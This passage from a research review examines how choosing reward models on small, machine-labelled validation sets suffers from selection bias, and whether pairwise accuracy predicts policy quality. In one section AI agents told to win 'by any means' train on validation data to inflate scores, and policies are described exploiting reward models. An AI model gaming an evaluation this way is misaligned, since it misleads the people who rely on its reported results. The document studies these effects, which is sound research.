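DARE merges with the same method and weight but different densities have scores with a typical standard deviation of 1.5 points. Independent errors alone would produce 2.5, and real differences between the merges could only widen the spread, so the correlation between these merges' errors must be roughly 0.6 or higher.

Excluding weighted averaging, whose poor scores would distort the spread, the other 47 scores have a standard deviation of 2.0 points with Tulu-2.5 and 2.2 with Tulu-3. If noise alone has a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the earlier formula implies that about half of each winner's lead over the average is luck. The best Tulu-3 merge would then be about 55.6% accurate on fresh data instead of 58.0%, and the best Tulu-2.5 merge about 54.7% instead of 56.5%.

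This estimate could be too high or too low. Merges further apart on the grid probably have less correlated errors, which would make chance differences between their scores larger. On the other hand, some of the 1.5 points may be real differences between densities. A list of which pairs each merge got right would resolve most of this uncertainty, but the paper reports only totals.

### What happened to the winners

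Li and colleagues tested the winning merges on *VL-RewardBench* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2024), a set of 1,250 preference pairs with images. The pairs come from seven datasets, including RLAIF-V, and 749 of them are about hallucination. The benchmark therefore closely resembles the validation set, but people checked all of its labels.

The second kind of test was best-of-8 sampling on TextVQA, a set of questions about text in images. The vision model wrote eight short answers to each of 5,000 questions, and the merged reward model picked one. Random picks were correct 48.2% of the time.

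| Winning merge | Validation | VL-RewardBench | TextVQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu-2.5, weighted averaging | 52.5 | 51.0 | 54.7 |
| Tulu-2.5, task arithmetic | 55.3 | 57.9 | 59.0 |
| Tulu-2.5, TIES | 53.8 | 56.2 | **64.2** |
| Tulu-2.5, DARE + task arithmetic | **56.5** | **59.7** | 58.8 |
| Tulu-2.5, DARE + TIES | 56.0 | 57.4 | 57.3 |
| Tulu-3, weighted averaging | 52.0 | 51.5 | 45.8 |
| Tulu-3, task arithmetic | 55.3 | 63.7 | 36.0 |
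| Tulu-3, TIES | 54.3 | **66.0** | 28.3 |
| Tulu-3, DARE + task arithmetic | **58.0** | 65.4 | 36.1 |
| Tulu-3, DARE + TIES | 56.8 | 63.2 | **56.9** |

The validation scores were a useful guide to performance on VL-RewardBench. Weighted averaging ranked last in validation for both reward models, and it was also last on the benchmark, by 5 points or more. The validation winner was the best on the benchmark with Tulu-2.5 and 0.6 points behind the best with Tulu-3. The merges were much better than their parents. The vision model scored 42.9% and Tulu-3 alone scored 43.0%, compared with 65.4% for the validation winner.

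On TextVQA, the same Tulu-3 merge scored 36.1%, 12 points worse than picking answers at random. The best DARE-TIES merge got only five fewer validation pairs right, and it scored 56.9% on TextVQA. A team that used the validation scores to choose a reward model for short answers about images would have lost more than 20 points.

### Noise, wrong labels or the wrong task

Sampling noise in the test results is too small to matter here, with a standard error of about 0.7 points on 5,000 questions. Noise in the validation scores could easily have reversed the ranking of two merges separated by five pairs, but it doesn't explain why the winner does worse than random picking. A merge chosen by luck should be ordinary, but four of the five Tulu-3 winners scored below 48.2% on TextVQA.

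Wrong labels are not a good explanation either. If the labeller had favoured bad merges, those merges should have done badly on VL-RewardBench, where people had checked the labels. Yet the Tulu-3 merge made with TIES was right on 74.1% of the VL-RewardBench hallucination pairs, more than any other merge, but got the lowest TextVQA score of all, at 28.3%.

The remaining explanation is the change of task. At least for these merges, choosing the less hallucinated of two responses is evidently a different skill from choosing the correct short answer out of eight. The questions may not differ much, since RLAIF-V also draws some of its prompts from TextVQA. More pairs of the same kind, or perfect labels for the existing ones, would probably not have prevented the bad choice.

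Some of the problem came from the reward model. Tulu-3 cannot process images, and it scored 27.4% on TextVQA on its own. A model that judged answers without the image should do about as well as random picking, so Tulu-3 must systematically score wrong answers above right ones. It may give higher scores to longer answers, which would hardly affect the validation scores because RLAIF-V matches the average lengths of preferred and rejected responses. This is a guess, because Li and colleagues do not report the lengths of the chosen TextVQA answers.

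When they tested the merges without the image, the Tulu-3 merge of DARE with TIES fell from 56.9% to 27.7%, so this merge used the image when picking short answers. The validation winner rose from 36.1% to 41.9%, so the image made its choices worse. On VL-RewardBench, both merges did better with the image, by 14.2 and 12.1 points. Each result comes from a single random deletion, so another merge of DARE with TIES might not do as well on TextVQA.

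Benchmark accuracy can predict best-of-N results in other settings. Across six vision models used as judges, VL-RewardBench reports correlations above 0.9 between accuracy on its benchmark and gains from best-of-8 sampling. But it measured those gains on MMMU-Pro, so a team that needed TextVQA answers could not have relied on the correlations.

The data are not enough to separate sampling noise from label error in the validation scores. Random labelling mistakes at the reported rates would not bring the scores so close to 50%. Even if 10% of the machine labels were wrong, a merge that scored 58% against them would score only 60% against human labels. Pairs without a real difference could have a larger effect. If a careful person would call half the validation pairs ties, a merge that was right on 66% of the others would score 58% overall.

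One person could relabel all 400 pairs in a little over seven hours, based on the 65 seconds or so that the VL-RewardBench annotators needed per pair. Their checks reduced 3,785 pairs to 932. Those 3,785 were pairs that four small models had all misjudged, so wrong and ambiguous labels were probably much more common among them than in the original datasets. The share removed is therefore not a reliable estimate of how many machine labels are bad in general.

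### DogeRM's 32 mathematics pairs

Lin and colleagues used a much smaller validation set when they built DogeRM. They report choosing the mixing weight using the mathematics and code parts of a test set called Auto-J Eval.

The DogeRM paper names GPT-4 as the labeller, but this appears to be a mistake. The test set comes from *Generative Judge for Evaluating Alignment* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2023), which reports that humans labelled the 1,392 pairs and that GPT-4 was used to produce training data. The difference matters because GPT-4 agreed with the human labels on only 68.3% of the code pairs and 51.4% of the exam questions, with ties allowed as an answer. DogeRM is therefore evidence about small validation sets, but probably not about machine-labelled ones.

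Lin and colleagues do not state how many pairs were left after they removed ties. Nearly all their reported accuracies are consistent with 32 mathematics pairs and 84 code pairs. For example, 84.4%, 87.5% and 90.6% are 27, 28 and 29 out of 32. Two mathematics figures, 84.2% and 90.2%, do not fit and may be misprints. If these sizes are right, one mathematics pair changes the mathematics score by 3.1 points, and that score's standard error is about 6 points.

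On these 32 pairs, merging gained exactly one correct answer, whichever model they merged in. RewardBench, with 447 mathematics pairs, showed how different the merges really were:

| Merge | Auto-J mathematics, before and after | RewardBench mathematics, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 reward model + MetaMath | 27 → 28 of 32 | 68.2 → 79.6 |
| LLaMA-2 reward model + MAmmoTH | 27 → 28 of 32 | 68.2 → 85.2 |
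| LLaMA-2 reward model + code model | 27 → 28 of 32 | 68.2 → 71.8 |
| Mistral reward model + MAmmoTH2-Plus | 28 → 29 of 32 | 55.0 → 85.0 |

The gains of 11.4 and 17.0 points from the two LLaMA-2 mathematics models are far too large to come from luck in choosing a mixing weight. Some of the improvement may come from style, because the better answer in each RewardBench mathematics pair is a reference solution and the worse one was written by GPT-4. But the merged models also did better at choosing among 16 answers to school mathematics problems, where accuracy rose from 35.3% to 40.7% with MetaMath and 40.5% with MAmmoTH.

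A large effect can therefore appear even when selection is very crude, but the 32 pairs contributed little to it here. Merging worked over a wide range of mixing weights, so a sensible guess would probably have done as well. If a team had used these pairs to choose which model to merge, three options would have tied, even though their RewardBench scores differ by up to 13 points.

Lin and colleagues also trained the reward model directly on the small sets. After training on the 84 code pairs, it got 75 of them right instead of 64, a gain of 13 points, but its accuracy on RewardBench code barely changed, from 78.9% to 78.8%. Training could adjust billions of weights to fit those 84 pairs, while the merge search tuned only one number.

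## How much overfitting has been measured

Both merge searches in the last section tested their winners on other benchmarks, so readers can only estimate how much luck raised the validation scores. Other researchers have measured this effect by scoring the chosen model on examples not used to choose it. They have mostly found very little overfitting with 5,000 or more validation examples, but with a few hundred, even a simple random search inflates the winner's validation score by a point or two.

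### Reused public benchmarks

The best-known evidence comes from *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019). Researchers had been comparing image classifiers on the same public test images for years, so Recht, Roelofs and colleagues collected new test images for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, following the original procedures. Accuracy fell by 3% to 15% on CIFAR-10 and by 11% to 14% on ImageNet, but the models kept roughly the same order, and most gains on the old images carried over to the new ones. If those gains had come from overfitting, they should have shrunk or vanished. The drop seems to come mainly from differences between the old and new images.

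In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, Roelofs, Shankar and colleagues (2019) studied more than 100 contests on Kaggle, a website for machine learning competitions. Entrants see their scores on a public leaderboard while they work, but a separate test set decides the final ranking. Roelofs and colleagues compared the two rankings and found little sign of substantial overfitting.

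### Research agents and short prompts

*What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) looked for overfitting in searches run by AI agents and tested a possible reason why it is rare. A search can only tailor a model to a validation set by carrying information about that set into the model. If a few words are enough to explain how to build the model, little of that information can have reached it.

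Separate instances of Claude Opus fill three roles. For up to several hundred rounds, the explorer edits a training script, trains a model and submits it for a validation score, without seeing the validation examples. Whenever the score reaches a new best, the compressor reads the record of the search and describes the strategy in at most 64 tokens (words or pieces of words), and again in at most 32. The reproducer rebuilds the model from this description and the training data, without the validation data or the explorer's code. One 64-token description named a pretrained language model, a learning rate, a batch size and little else.

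The eight tasks included census data, image classification and language modelling. Most had 5,000 to 50,000 validation examples and a holdout of the same size that the agents never saw. The explorer's validation and holdout results stayed close on all eight tasks. The reproducers came within 5% of the explorer's validation result, or beat it, on 38 of the 41 new bests at both prompt lengths. The three failures were on ImageNet and CIFAR-10. Reproducers with a blank description did only about as well as the explorer's first version, so the descriptions carried useful information.

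In a second experiment, the explorer learned only whether each new model had beaten the previous best. On all eight tasks, it did at least as well on the holdout as an explorer that saw full scores. On the five classification tasks, validation and holdout accuracy in these runs differed by 0.0 to 1.9 points. The standard errors on sets this large are below one point, so the largest gaps may be real overfitting.

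### The reward model result

One of the eight tasks was to train a reward model. The explorer started from GPT-2, a small 2019 language model, and had 160,000 training pairs from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of human preferences for helpful and harmless responses. The validation and holdout sets had 5,000 pairs each. Bertran and colleagues measured the Bradley–Terry loss instead of pairwise accuracy. The search produced four new bests, and the reproducers matched all four with either prompt length.

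The 5% rule makes this result weaker than it sounds. The explorer's first version had a holdout loss of 0.672. A reward model that gave every response the same score would have a loss of 0.693, only about 3% worse, so it would have counted as a successful reproduction. It would fail the test only if the explorer's loss were below about 0.66. The better evidence is that the validation and holdout losses stayed close throughout the search. Reproducers with a blank description also did not come near the later versions' losses, so the search had found real improvements.

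### Agents told to win at all costs

Bertran and colleagues also tried to make the agents overfit. They told explorers to maximise the validation result by any means and let them open the validation examples and labels. On some tasks they shrank the validation set to as few as 200 images or added wrong labels. The validation result was more than 10% better than the holdout result at 38 of 102 checkpoints. Reproducers with 128-token descriptions failed to match the explorer at every one of those 38 checkpoints and at 6 of the other 64.

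The agents got these scores by training on the validation data. On the reward model task, for example, the explorer fine-tuned its model on the validation pairs. The 38 checkpoints therefore show how badly scores can mislead when validation data leaks into training, but they don't estimate the effect of selection alone.

The reproduction test can detect a model that has memorised validation data, but not the winner's curse among candidates with short recipes, such as DARE merges. Suppose a DARE merge wins because its settings happen to suit the validation pairs. Its full recipe is a method, a weight, a density and a random seed, which fits easily into 32 tokens. A reproducer that followed the recipe would build the same merge and get the same lucky score on those pairs.

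The mathematical guarantee doesn't help with small validation sets either. For a 32-token description and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, it guarantees with 95% probability that the reproduced model's accuracy on a 5,000-example validation set is within 20 points of its accuracy on fresh data. With 400 validation examples, the margin is 69 points. Bertran and colleagues acknowledge that the bound is loose because it counts every possible string of tokens as a strategy.

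### Choosing settings on the test set

Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, offer the most useful measurements for a team with a few hundred pairs. In each run, they split a dataset at random into training, validation and test sets, with the last two equal in size. They trained 30 versions of a model with random settings and seeds, then picked one winner by validation accuracy and another by test accuracy. Their measure of overfitting compares the two winners on the test set:

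$$\Delta = A(\lambda_{\text{test}}, D_{\text{test}}) - A(\lambda_{\text{val}}, D_{\text{test}})$$

$A$ is accuracy, $D_{\text{test}}$ is the test set, and $\lambda_{\text{test}}$ and $\lambda_{\text{val}}$ are the settings that scored highest on the test and validation sets. The gap cannot be negative, because $\lambda_{\text{test}}$ has the highest test accuracy by definition. The study repeated this 30 times for each of eight models on five datasets, which required training 36,000 models.

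The average gap is the selection bias from picking the best of a fixed list of 30 candidates. Fregonara and colleagues call it adaptive overfitting, but all their candidates came from random search, so no candidate depended on an earlier score. The test set played no part in choosing the validation winner, so that winner's test score is right on average. Because the two sets are the same size, the two winners are also equally good on average, so the average gap comes from luck in the test winner's score.

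The table gives the gaps in percentage points. The last column is the standard error times 2.04, which is the average bias that would come from selecting the best of 30 equally good candidates with independent errors.

| Dataset | Test examples | Average gap | Range over eight models | Equal, independent candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small images) | 11,040 | 0.1 | 0.1 to 0.2 | 0.5 |
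| CoLA (is a sentence grammatical?) | 1,763 | 0.6 | 0.2 to 0.9 | 1.8 |
| MRPC (do two sentences mean the same?) | 750 | 1.3 | 1.0 to 1.6 | 2.7 |
| MNIST-1D (simplified digits) | 736 | 1.1 | 0.7 to 1.6 | 3.7 |
| RTE (does one sentence follow from another?) | 509 | 1.8 | 1.3 to 2.8 | 4.2 |

The measured bias is between a quarter and a half of the figure in the last column. This is about what one would expect, since shared mistakes and real differences in quality should both reduce the bias. RTE is most like a small set of preference pairs, because each question has two possible answers and the models averaged 68%. If the bias scales with the standard error, 400 such questions would give a bias of about 2 points.

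Settings chosen on the test set were little worse than those chosen on the validation set. The gap was zero in 48% of the CIFAR-10 runs and 41% of the MNIST-1D runs, nearly always because the same settings scored best on both sets. On the three language datasets, it was zero in 13% to 26% of runs. Fregonara and colleagues also tested the chosen CIFAR-10 settings on 2,000 newer images, where those chosen on the validation set averaged 86.16% and those chosen on the test set averaged 86.12%. When they used the same set to choose settings for all eight models, switching from validation to test left the ranking unchanged on three datasets. On the other two, one pair of nearly tied models changed places.

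The paper concludes that tuning on the test set is fairly harmless if everyone does it. The condition matters on RTE, where the two best models, RoBERTa and DeBERTa, scored 73.6% and 73.1% with validation tuning. If only DeBERTa's developers had tuned on the test set, they would have reported 74.7% and taken first place.

Fregonara and colleagues also point out that the gap is usually smaller than the variation between runs, which had a standard deviation of 1.8 to 2.7 points on RTE. Averaging over more runs reduces this variation because it goes in both directions, but it doesn't reduce the gap, which always inflates the winner's score.

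### A search that improved only its validation score

In *CUA-Speedrun*, Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues (2026) report a much worse case. They wanted a shorter version of OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark of desktop computer tasks for AI agents. They gave a coding agent the results of six models on 107 tasks and asked it to devise a method that picks 32 tasks and uses a new model's scores on them to predict its score on the full set. To test each method, they fitted it to five of the models and measured its prediction error on the sixth, repeating this until each model had been left out once. The coding agent saw the error and revised its method. They kept a seventh model hidden until the end.

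Over 34 methods, the validation error fell from 2.43 percentage points to 0.01, while the error on the seventh model rose from 3.90 to 4.00. The validation set effectively had six examples, and the coding agent could change the choice of tasks and the prediction rule. It could also use the six models' results, which gave it far more to fit than a single score per attempt.

The result from a single hidden model is weak evidence that the methods did not improve at all, since the error for another model might have fallen. But it is enough to show that the validation error had become meaningless.

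### Inconsistent scoring on MLE-bench

MLE-bench tests AI agents on 75 past Kaggle competitions, where they can earn medals by doing as well as the best human entrants. An agent typically writes many solutions and submits the one with the best validation score. In a 2025 experiment by Toledo and colleagues, cited in *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026), choosing by test score instead raised the medal rate by 9 to 13 points. As in the comparison by Fregonara and colleagues, part of the difference is luck in the test scores, so no selection method could recover all of it without the test labels.

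Hambardzumyan and colleagues suspected that the scoring itself was unreliable. In earlier systems, agents split the data in their own ways and reported their own scores. A poor solution could win because it had an easy split, or because a bug in its scoring code produced a perfect result. For AIRA2, their own research agent, they made three changes:

1. They split the labelled data once and used the same split for every solution: 80% for training, 10% for scores during the search and 10% for the final choice.
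2. They scored every solution in a separate environment, so that agents saw the scores but not the labels.
3. They chose the final solution on the last 10%, which had no influence on the search.

They tested the system on 30 of the competitions, with three runs each. The table gives the average percentage of human entrants that the agent beat:

| | 3 hours | 24 hours | 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
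| With the three changes | 59.9 | 71.8 | 76.0 |
| Without them | 43.4 | 56.8 | 56.3 |

The paper's text gives the gains in the table as 13.0 and 18.4 points at 24 and 72 hours, slightly less than the table's averages imply. The share of runs with a medal also rose, from 46.5% to 57.8% after 24 hours and from 47.5% to 61.1% after 72. Two more days of searching brought no improvement without the changes, but with them the agent kept improving and came within about 4 points of what choosing by test score would have achieved.

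Making the final choice by the search scores worked almost as well as using a separate set, so most of the gain must have come from the other two changes. Hambardzumyan and colleagues conclude that the earlier decline was caused by noisy evaluation rather than by agents memorising the data. However, selecting a solution because it scored well on an easy split is still an example of the winner's curse.

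When all candidates are evaluated on the same examples, their shared errors reduce the bias. Evaluating each candidate on its own split loses this benefit, because an easy split raises only that candidate's score.

Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé (2026), in *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need*, found a similar pattern with newer agents. When an agent made independent attempts and submitted the one with the best validation score, the submission finished 6.8 percentile points below the attempt with the best test score. When the agent worked in one long session, the shortfall was 1.9 points. Brilliantov and colleagues suggest this was because the agent reused the same validation code throughout the session, which made its scores easier to compare.

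They also tried three parallel sessions on a smaller group of tasks. The best available solution improved from 69.3 to 71.8, but the submitted one improved only from 66.5 to 67.8, well within the margin of error, so the extra candidates were of little use without a reliable way to pick the best one.

Other agents have overfitted much less under consistent scoring. In *FML-bench*, Zou, Lam and colleagues (2026) ran six research agents three times on each of 18 tasks, with 100 steps per run and the same scoring code for all. They measured improvement on a scale where 1 is the distance between the worst and best possible results. The agents' average improvements on test data were between 0.13 and 0.19, and their validation and test improvements differed by 0.025 to 0.045 on average. Because the test improvement may sometimes have been the larger of the two, validation overstated improvement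 by at most these amounts on average. At least three quarters of each agent's average validation improvement therefore carried over to the test data.

### Why the results differ

The size of the validation set explains much of the pattern. Take the earlier example of 58 candidates with a disagreement rate of 7.5% and true accuracies with a standard deviation of 1 point:

| | 400 pairs | 5,000 pairs |
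|---|---|---|
| Selection bias | 1.6 points | 0.2 points |
| Selection regret | 0.6 points | 0.1 points |
| Share of the winner's lead due to luck | 48% | 7% |

Increasing the validation set from 400 to 5,000 pairs reduces the noise by a factor of 3.5, but it reduces the bias by a factor of about nine because real differences between candidates now mostly determine which one wins. Checking the winner on another 5,000 pairs would give a standard error of about 0.6 points at 75% accuracy, too large to reveal a bias of 0.2 points. A study of this size could therefore show no visible overfitting even if selection on 400 pairs produces a serious winner's curse.

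The size of the real gains matters for the same reason. The explorers in Bertran and colleagues' experiments could choose among very different training strategies. On a synthetic gene-expression task, the first version was 57% accurate, and a search given only whether each model was a new best reached 75%. That gain was far larger than the standard error, which was about 0.3 points with 20,000 validation examples. By contrast, neighbouring settings in a merge grid may differ by less than a point.

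The number of candidates has a weaker effect. Going from 30 equally good candidates to 100 would raise the bias by less than a quarter. When Fregonara and colleagues tried 100 settings for one MNIST-1D model, with 10,000 test examples, the same settings still scored best on both sets in 16 of 30 runs. The bias is smaller still when the candidates are similar, as the gaps in their main experiments suggest.

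In the worst cases, agents could open the validation data and trained on it. Agents that saw only a score, or only whether they had set a new best, overfitted little on large validation sets. A merge search normally returns one score per merge, but the person or agent running it can often read the pairs as well. Storing the pairs where an agent cannot open them prevents the most damaging form of overfitting in these studies and takes almost no effort.

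### From 5,000 examples to 400 machine-labelled pairs

The evidence applies fairly well to a fixed list of candidates. The RTE result implies a bias of about 2 points for 30 candidates on 400 examples, and the earlier formula gives 2.2 points for 58 equally good merges with a correlation of 0.8. Selection from a list this short could therefore produce a 2-point gain on 400 pairs by luck alone, but it is very unlikely to produce a 10-point gain.

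Adaptive searches are harder to judge because Fregonara and colleagues did not test them, and the explorers that behaved well in Bertran and colleagues' tests had at least 5,000 validation examples. Their reward model run, the most direct evidence here on reward model selection, shows that an agent can reuse 5,000 human-labelled pairs many times without obvious damage. A team with 400 pairs has 3.5 times as much noise in every score, and an adaptive search can build each new candidate on that noise.

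None of these comparisons can detect systematic errors in machine labels. Bertran and colleagues took their validation and holdout pairs from the same source, so any such errors would affect both sets equally. Candidate B from the earlier example would keep its false lead on a fresh machine-labelled holdout, so a team could find no overfitting and still have chosen the wrong reward model.

Random labelling mistakes increase the ordinary bias only slightly. For the 58 candidates on 400 pairs, a 20% error rate raises it from 1.6 points to 1.9.

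A team that has more machine-labelled pairs can measure its selection bias without training anything. It scores every merge on, say, 4,000 pairs, then repeatedly draws 400 of them at random, picks the merge that scores best on those and checks that merge's score on the other 3,600. The average drop in score is the selection bias from choosing among that fixed list of merges with 400 pairs. Hu and Tang used this kind of repeated splitting for rewritten instructions. For merges, it would replace a guess about the correlation with a measurement.

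## Whether a higher-scoring reward model trains a better policy

A team could pick the wrong reward model even if its validation scores had no sampling noise or labelling mistakes. Pairwise accuracy measures how often a reward model correctly ranks pairs from a fixed set of responses. Best-of-N sampling and reinforcement learning search for the responses the model scores highest, so its errors on those responses matter much more than its errors on the rest.

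Suppose one response in 100 is junk, and a reward model has a flaw that makes it score junk above everything else. If each validation pair contains two random responses, about 2% of pairs contain exactly one junk response, so the flaw lowers accuracy by at most 2 points. In best-of-64 sampling, 47% of prompts have at least one junk response, and the system returns a junk one for each of those prompts. Reinforcement learning can do more damage, because the policy can learn to write junk every time.

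In reward overoptimisation, the reward model's scores keep rising as optimisation continues, but true quality levels off and often falls. To study this, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton replaced human judges with a large "gold" reward model whose scores count as the truth. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2024) used the same approach, with a 7-billion-parameter gold model and smaller reward models trained on its labels. This makes true quality easy to measure, but a gold model has its own flaws.

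### What one point of accuracy is worth

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, work through the simplest case, in which a reward model's score is the true quality of a response plus independent noise, and both follow normal curves. Let $\kappa$ be the correlation between score and true quality. On average, only a share $\kappa^2$ of a response's lead in score is then real. For random pairs, a standard result for normal variables links $\kappa$ to pairwise accuracy:

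$$\text{accuracy} = \frac12 + \frac{1}{\pi}\arcsin \kappa$$

It also follows that best-of-N sampling achieves a share $\kappa$ of the improvement a perfect reward model would give. This share is 71% at 75% accuracy and 73% at 76%, so one more point of accuracy adds about 2% of the possible improvement.

Searching more candidates usually raises the winner's true accuracy by less than a point. In the earlier example, with 400 pairs and a standard deviation of 1 point in true accuracy, going from 58 candidates to 1,000 raises it by about 0.7 points, which is worth about 1.5% of the possible improvement.

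In this simple case, true quality never falls as N grows. Wen and colleagues found that real reward models often behave differently. With one gold model, true quality barely fell even under heavy optimisation, but with another it fell for nearly every reward model they tried, although the accuracies were similar. Such declines suggest systematic errors, like the junk in the example, which barely affect pairwise accuracy.

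### How well accuracy predicts policy quality

For their main experiment, Wen and colleagues trained ten reward models from Llama 3 8B on the same preference data, but reversed a different share of the labels for each. Each model served as the gold standard for the other nine, giving 90 combinations. They measured accuracy on RewardBench and optimised a policy against each reward model, using both best-of-1,280 sampling and reinforcement learning with proximal policy optimisation (PPO). They then compared each policy's improvement with the improvement that optimising against the gold model would have produced.

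The rank correlation between a reward model's accuracy and its policy's result was 0.75 for best-of-N and 0.61 for PPO, although an appendix gives 0.48 for what appears to be the same PPO setting. The average reciprocal rank of the most accurate reward model's policy was 0.63 for best-of-N and 0.52 for PPO. This measure would be 1 if that policy always came first and 0.5 if it always came second.

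Accuracy is probably a worse guide in a typical merge search. Reversing labels produces reward models of very different quality, but when the ten models differed only in how much of the training data they were trained on, the correlation was much lower, perhaps because the models were so alike. Merges of the same two parents are likely to be alike too.

More validation data raised the correlation up to about 5,500 responses, after which it levelled off. The choice of prompts also mattered. Accuracy on mathematics pairs had a rank correlation of 0.61 with best-of-N results on mathematics prompts, but only 0.15 with PPO results.

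Frick and colleagues used human votes to test whether higher-scoring reward models train better policies. They had nine reward models choose among 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts, then used each model's choices to train a separate copy of Llama 3.1 8B. Visitors to Chatbot Arena compared the resulting policies in 12,190 votes. Accuracy on human preference pairs predicted the vote results better than any of the other measures. The correlation was highest, at 0.80, when the researchers scored each reward model by its weaker categories instead of its average, possibly because training exploits any weakness in the reward model.

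Even so, reward models with nearly equal accuracy produced different policies. On hard prompts, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B was right on 62.4% of pairs and InternLM2-7B-Reward on 62.1%. The policy trained with Skywork scored 1176 on the Arena's rating scale and the one trained with InternLM2 scored 1204, so the InternLM2 policy would win about 54% of votes between them. Four of the nine policies scored slightly below the model they started from, though by less than the margin of error.

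The link looks even weaker in recent reinforcement learning work. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) trained four small language models with each of 13 reward models, three times each, and used another reward model as the gold standard. The correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the policy's improvement stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. The 13 reward models' scores on RewardBench 2 varied widely. *Whether or Where?* (2026) notes that this benchmark explicitly connects its scores to best-of-N and training results. Shang and colleagues got similar results when they measured accuracy on RewardBench 2 instead of the training prompts.

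They also explain how a reward model's error can help training. Suppose a policy often writes an adequate answer and rarely an excellent one. In their simplified setting, training raises a response's odds at a rate that depends on the product of its current probability and how far its reward exceeds the average. The adequate answer therefore gains first, and the policy can get stuck on it. A reward model that wrongly gives the adequate answer a low score is less accurate, but it steers the policy towards the excellent one. Their adjusted accuracy measure ignores errors where the worse response still scores below the policy's average. It usually predicted results better than standard accuracy did, but the correlation was still below 0.4.

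The size of the gaps between a reward model's scores also affects training. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a reward model that orders every response correctly can train a policy less well than a less accurate one if its scores are nearly equal, because they give training little signal. The paper also proves that perfect ordering is always optimal for best-of-N sampling, which uses only the order of the scores.

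*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) compares reward models with 7 to 72 billion parameters under the same training recipe. RewardBench scores tracked quality overall, but a higher score did not always give a better policy, and the reward model's resistance to exploitation mattered more. The policy trained with the 7-billion-parameter reward model tended to raise its scores by writing longer answers, while answer lengths stayed much more stable with the 72-billion-parameter model.

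### Validation pairs that predict better

Some of the weakness comes from the pairs. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, compared 16 ways to build a mathematics test, using 14 reward models and 500 problems. To measure overoptimisation, they sampled up to 1,024 answers per problem and plotted the reward model's scores and the share of correct answers as the number of samples grew. They then divided the area between the two curves by the area under the curve for correct answers, which gives zero when the curves coincide.

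The table shows four of the designs and best-of-64 sampling. The middle column is the share of the variation in overoptimisation that each test explains. The last column is the rank correlation with PPO results, calculated from the individual scores of the ten reward models used to train MetaMATH-Mistral-7B.

| Test | Overoptimisation explained | Rank correlation with PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Human solution against a wrong GPT-4 answer, as in RewardBench | 3% | −0.16 |
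| Rewritten solution against one wrong answer in three styles | 21% | 0.39 |
| Rewritten solution against a wrong answer from a random model | 82% | 0.88 |
| Three right and three wrong answers from random models, all nine pairs | 89% | 0.92 |
| Best-of-64 sampling | – | 0.87 |

The first design fails because human solutions average 219 tokens, compared with 407 for machine-written ones. A small OpenAssistant reward model scored 95.1% on this design, but 20.2% after GPT-4o rewrote the human solutions. In best-of-64 sampling, it was the worst of the 14 reward models, with 26.2% of answers correct. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B scored 66.4% on the first design but reached 52.8% in best-of-64 sampling. DogeRM's 17-point gain on RewardBench mathematics was measured on pairs of this kind.

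Good pairs can therefore predict training results about as well as best-of-N sampling, at least when the pairs, the sampling test and the final evaluation all use the same problems. With ten reward models, the differences between the last three correlations mean little. Kim and colleagues warn against choosing a test only for its link to overoptimisation, because the designs with the strongest link predicted PPO results slightly worse than some others.

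### Equal accuracy, different seeds

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, show that validation accuracy can miss large differences between reward models. They pretrained five copies of the language model T5 that differed only in random seed, then fine-tuned each copy five times with different seeds, which gave 25 reward models for each task and model size. On summarising forum posts, the 25 models of the largest size had an average validation accuracy of 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. On conversations with an assistant, the figures were 69.2% and 0.6 points.

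Given 16 responses to the same prompt, two of these near-equal reward models with different pretraining seeds gave different responses the top score more than half the time, on both tasks and at every size. Each model also scored its own top choices much higher than models with other pretraining seeds did. Agreement between the reward models fell further when Eisenstein and colleagues trained a summarisation policy against one of them, especially when they let the policy move far from its starting point.

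Reward models that shared a pretraining seed agreed more, partly because they made the same errors, and they overrated each other's selections. The same is likely true of merges built from the same parents, so a second merge is a poor check on the first one's selections.

### Trying out two or three finalists

If the leading candidates are within a point or two of each other, a team will probably learn more from using them than from searching further. This is an inference, because none of these studies compared merges from a single search. The merge search on 400 machine-labelled pairs supports it, because best-of-8 sampling on TextVQA revealed a failure that did not show up in the validation scores.

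A best-of-N trial is the cheaper kind. The policy writes one batch of responses, every finalist scores the same batch, and people or a program judge the responses that the finalists pick. The judge should not be the model that labelled the validation set, because it would repeat its own mistakes. If a program can check every response, one batch of $N$ responses per prompt also shows what happens at every smaller $n$. Sort the responses from lowest to highest score and let $q_i$ be the true quality of the $i$-th. The estimate that Coste and colleagues use for the quality of best-of-$n$ is

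$$\hat Q_n = \sum_{i=n}^{N} \frac{\binom{i-1}{n-1}}{\binom{N}{n}}\, q_i$$

The fraction is the probability that response $i$ has the highest score in a random group of $n$. If a finalist's quality drops as $n$ rises from 16 to 64, it is already overoptimising.

Research experiments of this kind can be very large. Wen and colleagues sampled about 35 million responses, and Kim and colleagues needed over 500,000 for each reward model. Coste and colleagues used about 700 A100 hours on 12,500 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, with a 1.4-billion-parameter policy. At that rate, 64 responses to each of 400 prompts would take about an hour and a half. An 8-billion-parameter policy might need eight or nine hours, if the time grows in proportion to model size.

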